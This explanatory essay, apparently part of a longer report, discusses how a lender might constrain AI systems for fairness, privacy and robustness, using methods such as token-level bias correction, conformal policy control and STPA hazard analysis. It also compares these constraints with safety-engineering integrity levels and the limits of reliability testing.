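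In tests on 500 decisions about people, with the gap limited to 15 points, energy shields reversed an average of 24.7 decisions and finished with a gap of 2.6 points. Dynamic shields reversed an average of 5.9 but finished with a gap of 7.2 points, because they intervened only as much as the limit required. An energy shield makes the influence of earlier applicants more gradual, but it can also give two people with the same application and history different results by chance.

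### Correcting a language model as it writes

A guardrail can also change a language model's word choices before it finishes a reply. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *COFT*, apply the idea of a counterfactual test to each token:

1. Make a second copy of the prompt with sensitive words, such as those indicating gender, replaced by neutral markers.
2. Run the model on both prompts, followed by the reply so far.
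3. Blend the two sets of token scores: (1 − λ) × original score + λ × masked score.
4. Allow only tokens whose probability is above a threshold in both the blended and the masked version.
5. Draw the next token from the allowed ones, using the blended probabilities. If none qualifies, use the most probable blended token.

Suppose the model is choosing between "approve" and "refuse", and the probability of "approve" is 88 percent with the original prompt and 73 percent with the masked one. With λ at 0.6, roughly the value the researchers chose for one model, the blended probability is 80 percent. The correction reduces the influence of the sensitive words but doesn't remove it.

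The threshold comes from conformal calibration, which uses held-out examples to limit the average error rate on similar future ones. At the researchers' setting, the allowed set includes the correct next token at least 90 percent of the time. This guarantee limits how often the method excludes a correct token but not how often it allows a biased one, so a set containing the entire vocabulary would satisfy it. It also applies to one token at a time, on average over contexts like those used for calibration. Adding up the permitted errors over a 100-token reply gives no guarantee for the whole reply, and limiting the whole reply's error rate to 10 percent this way would require a limit of 0.1 percent per token. The guarantee does not cover tokens chosen by the fallback, which the method uses when no token qualifies.

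The measured results are better evidence that the method reduces bias. For LLaMA-2-13B, it cut biased answers on one benchmark from 27 to 14 percent. It also cut the gap in a hiring test from 18.4 to 11.8 points, which would still fail a 5-point limit. Accuracy on mathematics problems barely changed, and the model generated text about 10 percent more slowly. The method needs access to token scores and can't correct for clues that the masking misses. Masking could also remove information that the answer needs, such as a customer's sex when she asks about grants for women.

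### Limiting the risk of a new policy

When an assistant can take actions, the lender may want to prevent a new version from departing too far from one whose risk it knows. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, call the rule that gives each action its probability a policy. They cap the new policy π₁ at a multiple β of the safe old policy π₀:

π(action) ∝ min{π₁(action), β × π₀(action)}

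Suppose the old assistant waives a late fee in 2 percent of conversations and otherwise refers the customer to staff, while the new one would waive it in 40 percent. With β = 5, the cap reduces the 40 percent for waivers to 10 and leaves the 60 percent for referrals unchanged. Rescaling these to add up to 100 percent gives a waiver rate of about 14 percent.

To choose β, the software starts with a small value and increases it. At each value, it estimates the capped policy's harm from the old policy's records, giving more weight to actions that the capped policy would take more often. It also adds an allowance for one unseen case with the worst possible harm. It stops when the estimate exceeds the limit α and uses the last value that passed. The guarantee is

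expected harm ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

B is the greatest possible harm from one action, and ε measures how much the chosen β depends on any single record. This ε is unrelated to privacy. If α is 5 percent, B is 1 and ε is 0.02, the bound is 6.9 percent.

The proof assumes that the old policy's true risk is within α and that customers' requests don't change. It also requires exact weights, which take too much computation, so the researchers approximated them. The bound holds on average over requests and calibration data, so it doesn't show that a particular fee waiver is safe.

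In a simulated task based on designing biological molecules, more than 80 percent of an uncontrolled model's proposals eventually became unusable. The method controlled this rate, and moderate limits slightly improved the best designs because the model wasted fewer attempts. A related method removed doubtful claims from a language model's medical answers and kept the share of false claims among the rest at or below each chosen limit.

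These experiments allowed far more failures than the lender can accept for leaked balances. To certify a limit of one leak in 100,000 conversations, the lender would need about 100,000 past conversations without a leak, even if the new assistant behaved exactly like the old one. With fewer conversations, the allowance for the unseen case would exceed the limit by itself.

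## Where the analogy with safety engineering holds

Monitors and guardrails enforce a limit that somebody has already chosen. Before choosing a limit, safety engineers ask which harm it should prevent and who has the power to prevent that harm. They also set numerical limits on how often equipment may fail. People who compare AI constraints with safety constraints may mean either practice, but the lender can adopt the analysis of harm and control much more easily than the numerical limits.

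### Safety as a control problem

Early safety methods treated an accident as a chain of failures, in which a valve sticks, the pressure rises and a tank bursts. In the early 2000s the safety engineer Nancy Leveson proposed a different model, because software had made another kind of accident common, in which every part works as designed but the parts interact dangerously. Leveson therefore treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its staff and managers, and an accident as a failure of control.

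In air traffic control, for example, the loss is the death of passengers, the hazard is two aircraft flying too close together, and the safety constraint is that aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart. The controller, here a person, enforces the constraint by giving instructions (control actions) and receives feedback from radar. If the controller's mental picture of the traffic is wrong, an instruction to descend can be an unsafe control action even though no equipment has broken.

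Leveson's hazard analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps:

1. List the losses and the hazards that could lead to them, and turn each hazard into a constraint.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each process and what feedback they receive.
3. For each control action, ask whether it would be unsafe to omit it, to take it, to take it at the wrong time, or to continue it for too long or too short a time.
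4. Ask why each unsafe action might happen, and write requirements that prevent it.

### From an unjust refusal to a constraint

The loss could be that a lender refuses a loan to a woman who would have repaid it, because the lender misjudges women. The hazard is that the lender's model approves a smaller share of creditworthy women than of creditworthy men. Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that the two shares must be within, say, 5 percentage points of each other.

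This is equal opportunity, not the limit on overall approval rates that the lender started with. The lender could meet the original limit by choosing women by lottery, so the analysis exposes a badly chosen constraint before any measurement, although it doesn't supply the number 5.

The next step is to list who can enforce the constraint.

| Controller | What it controls | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|
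| Board | Limits, and who may approve a release | Audits and complaints |
| Data team | Training data and the model | Repayment records and fairness tests |
| Release gate | Which version reaches applicants | Test results |
| Scoring model | Approvals and refusals | The application |
| Loan officer | Reversal of wrong refusals | The application, the model's reasons and the customer's account |

The table shows that a feedback loop is missing, because nobody learns which refused applicants would have repaid. Approving a few of them at random would provide that feedback.

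Each control action can then go wrong in several ways.

| Problem | Unsafe control action | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted | The loan officer leaves a wrong refusal in place | The screen shows only the score |
| Taken | The model refuses a woman who would repay | Staff recorded one late payment as a default |
| Too early | The data team releases a model before its fairness test ends | The sales department has set a deadline |
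| Stopped too soon | The board lifts a pause on automatic refusals after one good month | The board mistakes chance variation for improvement |

Each cause suggests a requirement. For example, the officer's screen must show the reasons for a refusal, and the release software must reject any model without a recorded pass. STPA thus supplements the statistical limit on approval rates with requirements that can be literal invariants, which are easier to check. Meeting all of them still doesn't prove that the gap in approval rates is small.

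### What studies of these methods found

Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), an older method, starts from components instead of losses. Engineers list the ways each part can fail and score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. They multiply the three scores and address the failures with the highest products first.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 people at six companies who assess or manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The researchers explained STPA and FMEA in about five minutes each and asked how the interviewees would use them. Interviewees liked the structure that both methods would bring to work they described as inconsistent. They found FMEA more familiar but thought STPA was better at including the people around a model.

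The interviewees also expected obstacles. Companies reward product teams for launches, and one manager thought companies would have to hire an entirely new type of person. Another interviewee said that nobody can tell whether some social risks are 10 or 90 percent likely, which is a serious problem for FMEA. If the lender gives mislabelled repayments 7 for severity and 8 for difficulty of detection, but the likelihood score could be anywhere from 2 to 9, the product of the three scores ranges from 112 to 504. These were first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering, so they are better evidence of whether companies would adopt the methods than of whether the methods work.

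Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three real projects: a model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a system that learns to adjust insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They changed little in the search for unsafe control actions, but had to add privacy, autonomy and creative diversity to the list of losses. They also added loss scenarios in which systems are retrained or put to new uses faster than their safeguards are updated. They found that a component's role can change. The sepsis model only advises doctors, but it becomes a controller if a hospital requires them to follow its alerts. The same would happen to the lender's scoring model if managers penalised officers for overruling it. One researcher led all three analyses, and the team checked the hazards against published work and with experts, so the study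 shows that the method is usable but doesn't show whether it prevents harm.

Fairness has received little attention in this field. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. All 31 concerned safety, five also covered security and two covered privacy, but the survey lists none that covered fairness. Only two of the papers modelled how people develop the system as well as how it operates. Leaving out development is a large omission for the lender, whose mislabelled repayments enter at that stage.

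Cost is another obstacle, and language models may reduce it. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. Analysing the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2. The exercise exposed a flaw in their first design, which included a monitoring dashboard but didn't ensure that anyone would look at it. But the 50 hazards ranged from sending walkers out in dangerous conditions to failing to personalise recommendations, so a person still had to decide which ones mattered. The researchers designed controls for only three.

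### The Social Responsibility Stack

Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, takes the control view furthest, by treating an AI system and the society around it as one process to keep within limits. The proposal has six layers:

1. Translate values into measurable constraints.
2. Model how the system affects people and institutions.
3. Build safeguards into the model, data and interface.
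4. Watch how users rely on the system, and help them question it.
5. Audit the deployed system continuously.
6. Give a governance body authority over thresholds, rollbacks and appeals.

In Basir's own loan example, the constraint limits how much the share of creditworthy people the model refuses can differ between groups. This matches the constraint STPA produced for the lender. Uncertain cases go to a person or a safe fallback. If monitoring finds a violation, the lender should choose the smallest intervention that brings the system back within its limits.

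Basir's proposed "fairness drift" signal shows how hard this is to specify. It measures the distance between a model's current predictions for a group and its baseline predictions. If the lender's model was unfair from the start and never changes, its drift is zero. If the lender corrects the model, the drift rises and could trigger a rollback to the unfair version. The signal would then conflict with the limit on wrongful refusals, which would require the correction.

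Control engineers can prove that a heating system will stay within a temperature range because they know how the room responds to heat. Basir's equations include a function for how the system and society respond to an intervention, but Basir does not specify it. Nobody knows this function for lending, where pausing automatic refusals could change who applies and who later repays. So Basir claims no formal guarantee that the system will stay within its limits, and leaves working implementations and their evaluation to future research.

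### Failures per demand and failures per hour

Safety engineering also uses numerical limits. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels for functions that protect people from hazards. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives the limits for these levels in two units.

| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
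|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Failure per demand suits equipment that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shutdown valve. Failure per hour suits a function that works continuously, such as steering, or that must act more than once a year. The columns roughly agree at one demand a year, since a valve that fails once in 10,000 demands would allow one dangerous event in 10,000 years, or about 10⁻⁸ per hour.

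Confusing the units can make a system look far safer than it is. The lender's limit of one leaked balance in 100,000 conversations resembles level 4 if each conversation counts as a demand. But at 10,000 conversations a day, it permits a leak every ten days. That is about 0.004 leaks per hour, or 400 times the highest rate that level 1 allows.

Engineers can calculate hardware failure rates from records of how often components break. Software doesn't wear out, and Werling and colleagues note that no statistical method for validating its reliability is broadly accepted. A higher level therefore also requires engineers to specify, review and test the software more carefully. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes the same division in civil aviation, where hardware has numerical targets and software has levels of development rigour.

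### The limits of testing

Engineers rely on process because testing alone can't show that a system meets the strictest limits. By the 3/n rule, it takes about 3 billion hours without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a system has fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. That is roughly 340,000 years on one computer, or 340 years on 1,000 computers. Any change to the software could invalidate the test results.

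Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined two possible shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers remove bugs. In one test program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent over the first six corrections. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

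The other shortcut is to have separate teams write versions of a program and combine the outputs by vote. This helps only if the versions rarely fail on the same inputs, and proving that joint failures are rare enough requires the same impossible amount of testing.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replies that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Ashmore adds that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risks they could have measured.

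Butler and Finelli's calculation also has an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but process them quickly. If a system received one input a month and each took a tenth of a second to test, the expected test time would be 16 days instead of more than a million years. The lender's scoring model is somewhat like this, because a computer can score a year's applications in seconds. But the lender lacks real applicants whose repayment it knows, and faster computers can't supply them.

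### Other kinds of evidence

Werling and colleagues describe how BMW assessed its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour. Their figures are illustrative. Suppose a car meets a vehicle partly blocking its lane once every 50 hours, one collision in ten would be fatal, and the designers allow this situation to cause 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. The car may then fail in at most one encounter in 2 million:

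10⁻⁹ ÷ (1/50 × 1/10) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

Testing a whole car often enough to show that it rarely fails would be impractical, so engineers use redundancy. Suppose a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect the person. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. Allowing for uncertainty, the engineers estimate their miss rates at about 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 percent. If the sensors fail independently, at least two will miss the same pedestrian about once in 90,000 encounters. Testing the complete car to reach that estimate would take about 100 times as many encounters.

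The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose heavy spray from lorries blinds all three sensors once in 10,000 encounters. The car's true failure rate would be ten times the estimate, yet a test of 1,000 encounters would contain no such case about 90 percent of the time. BMW's framework therefore includes a separate analysis of dependent failures, along with simulations and monitoring on the road.

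Pai uses a similar calculation for a neural network that warns taxiing pilots of no-entry signs. The network processes 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. If the network misses the sign in 10 percent of images, independently each time, the system overlooks about one sign in 20,000, well within Pai's limit of one in 5,000. But consecutive images look alike, and if glare spoiled all 12 whenever it spoiled one, the system would overlook one sign in ten.

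A monitor can provide further protection. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) simulated 100 difficult driving scenarios, and a pedestrian detector violated its requirement without warning in 31 of them. A separate monitor caught 29 of the 31, a detection rate with a 95 percent interval of about 79 to 99 percent. In the two it missed, the detector confidently mistook a pedestrian for something else, and the monitor had no rule covering that mistake. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, but the true rate could still be as high as 3.6 percent, which would cause a lot of unnecessary braking.

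### Machine learning in safety standards

Safety standards were written for faults that engineers can find and fix. ISO 26262, the main standard for electronics in cars, assumes that its starting specification is safe. A pedestrian detector can miss someone even when its code contains no error to fix. ISO 21448 covers such performance limits, but Werling and colleagues find it vague about how to divide a risk limit for the whole car among its components. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI. It assumes that this division has already been made, and it recommends the same methods at every integrity level.

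Pai expects aviation regulators to require learned components to meet numerical targets as well as standards of development rigour. This would be stricter in form than the rules for ordinary software. Pai's limit of one miss in ten images is loose enough to test in practice. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 26,000 independent images would be enough.

The rail industry is more cautious and uses AI only in functions that aren't critical to safety, as Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) write for the train manufacturer Alstom in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives general guidance on AI in safety functions, and a more detailed specification, TS 22440, is still in development. The guidance warns that some familiar software tests don't transfer to AI. For example, programmers often measure what share of a program's code their tests have run, but processing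 a single image can run nearly all of a neural network's code and reveal almost nothing about its behaviour.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues also observe that the target accuracy for AI models is usually 80 to 99 percent, far below what integrity levels require. The conclusion is right, but accuracy is measured per decision, while the railway limits are set per hour. An obstacle detector that is 99 percent accurate and makes ten decisions a second would be wrong 360 times an hour.

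### Six premises of the analogy

The comparison with safety engineering rests on several assumptions, and fairness, privacy and robustness satisfy different ones.

| Premise | Fairness | Privacy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People agree on the harm | No | Partly | Mostly |
| A violation is an identifiable event | Only between individuals | Only for disclosures | Yes, for pairs of inputs |
| Engineers can add a margin | Partly | Yes | Within limits |
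| Failures are independent | No | Differential privacy doesn't need this | Not under attack |
| Parts compose | No | Yes, for differential privacy | Loosely |
| The environment has limits | Rarely | Differential privacy doesn't need this | For certificates, not for conversation |

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon point out that engineers have traditionally used STPA where everyone agrees what is unsafe, such as an aircraft that could crash. Most people oppose unfair lending, but they disagree about which errors matter most. On privacy, people agree more that the assistant shouldn't reveal a stranger's balance than they do on what value ε should have. Robustness is the easiest case, since hardly anyone thinks a typing error should decide a loan.

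Aircraft engineers can't directly test for their agreed limit of about 10⁻⁹. Fairness has the opposite problem. With 5,000 applicants of each sex, the lender can measure its approval gap to within about 2 points, but nobody has agreed how large the gap may be. A legitimate decision about that limit would help the lender much more than extra data would.

Violations of these constraints can be harder to identify than a crash, which investigators can examine and learn from. A single refusal can't reveal a gap in approval rates between groups, and the applicant may never suspect one. Individual fairness and local robustness are closer to conventional safety, because one pair of inputs can prove a violation. A leaked account balance is also a clear event. But a training run can exceed its privacy limit with no visible effect, and an attacker who exploits this has a strong reason to hide it.

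Engineers can build in a safety margin by designing a bridge to carry several times its expected load. Privacy allows a similar margin. Reducing ε from 2 to 1 lowers the permitted factor from 7.4 to 2.7 without weakening anyone's protection, though it reduces accuracy. The lender can aim for an approval gap of 3 points to stay safely below its limit of 5, but moving further from one fairness limit can bring it closer to another, as when a constraint on approval rates widened the gap in equal opportunity. A robustness margin is too wide if the perturbation set includes differences that should affect the decision. A lender that tested for income errors of up to 50 percent would require the model to treat $30,000 and $45,000 alike.

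Aircraft engines usually wear out independently of one another, but the lender makes every decision with the same model, so one mistake about women can affect thousands of them. If ten lenders buy that model, a woman wrongly refused by one may be refused by all ten. Layers of protection can also share a weakness. Two filters that each miss 5 percent of leaked balances would together miss 0.25 percent if their errors were independent. But if both search for digits, both will miss a balance written out in words, and an attacker will look for such gaps. Differential privacy avoids this problem because the bound on total ε holds even when someone combines all the results, provided that each release uses fresh noise.

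The sensor calculation derives the reliability of a car from the reliability of its parts, but the fairness of a system can't be derived from the fairness of its parts in the same way. Suppose a lender checks income and then credit history, and 60 percent of men and 60 percent of women pass each check. If the same men tend to pass both, 55 percent of men might get a loan. If the two results are unrelated among women, only 36 percent of women will. The combined process then has a gap of 19 points, even though neither check has a gap on its own. Differential privacy is closer to the sensor case because the privacy losses of the parts add up to a known maximum for the whole. Robustness bounds can also be multiplied from layer to layer, but the result is often too loose to be useful.

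Safety engineers can limit the environment in which a system operates. BMW's system, for example, can hand control back to the driver when a traffic jam clears. The lender could likewise restrict its model to applicants who resemble past customers and send everyone else to staff. If most of the applicants sent to staff were recent immigrants and staff took three weeks to decide, the safeguard would itself cause unequal treatment. A robustness certificate applies within exact limits, but attackers can go beyond them, and nobody can list everything a customer might type to the assistant. Differential privacy doesn't require such a list because its guarantee covers every possible attack on the trained model.

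### Replies from defenders of the analogy

Defenders can answer that conventional safety limits also depend on value judgements. British safety practice, for example, requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. Werling and colleagues require an automated car to cause fewer injuries than human drivers do, by a factor that somebody has to choose. They also choose to exclude collisions that other road users cause and the system can't prevent.

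Safety limits depend on judgments about what is acceptable, as fairness limits do, so it is a mistake to call only the fairness limits arbitrary. But some difference remains. Airlines and passengers may disagree about how much to spend on preventing crashes, but they all want fewer crashes. In lending, a change that improves one measure of fairness can worsen another, so people may disagree about whether it is an improvement.

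A second reply is that safety engineering didn't begin with agreement either. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues note that medical-device and car companies adopted its methods alongside changes in regulation and in their own organisations. A financial regulator could set a fairness limit for lending, although the draft European standards leave such numbers to each company. Setting one for a general chatbot would be much harder, because the relevant harms depend on what people use it for.

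STPA needs neither failure probabilities nor independent parts, and it was designed for systems whose safety can't be deduced from their components. The lender can therefore use it even where the numerical part of the analogy fails, but the lender still has to decide which losses count. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender. STPA or FMEA might make such software slightly safer, but neither can determine whether anyone should build it.
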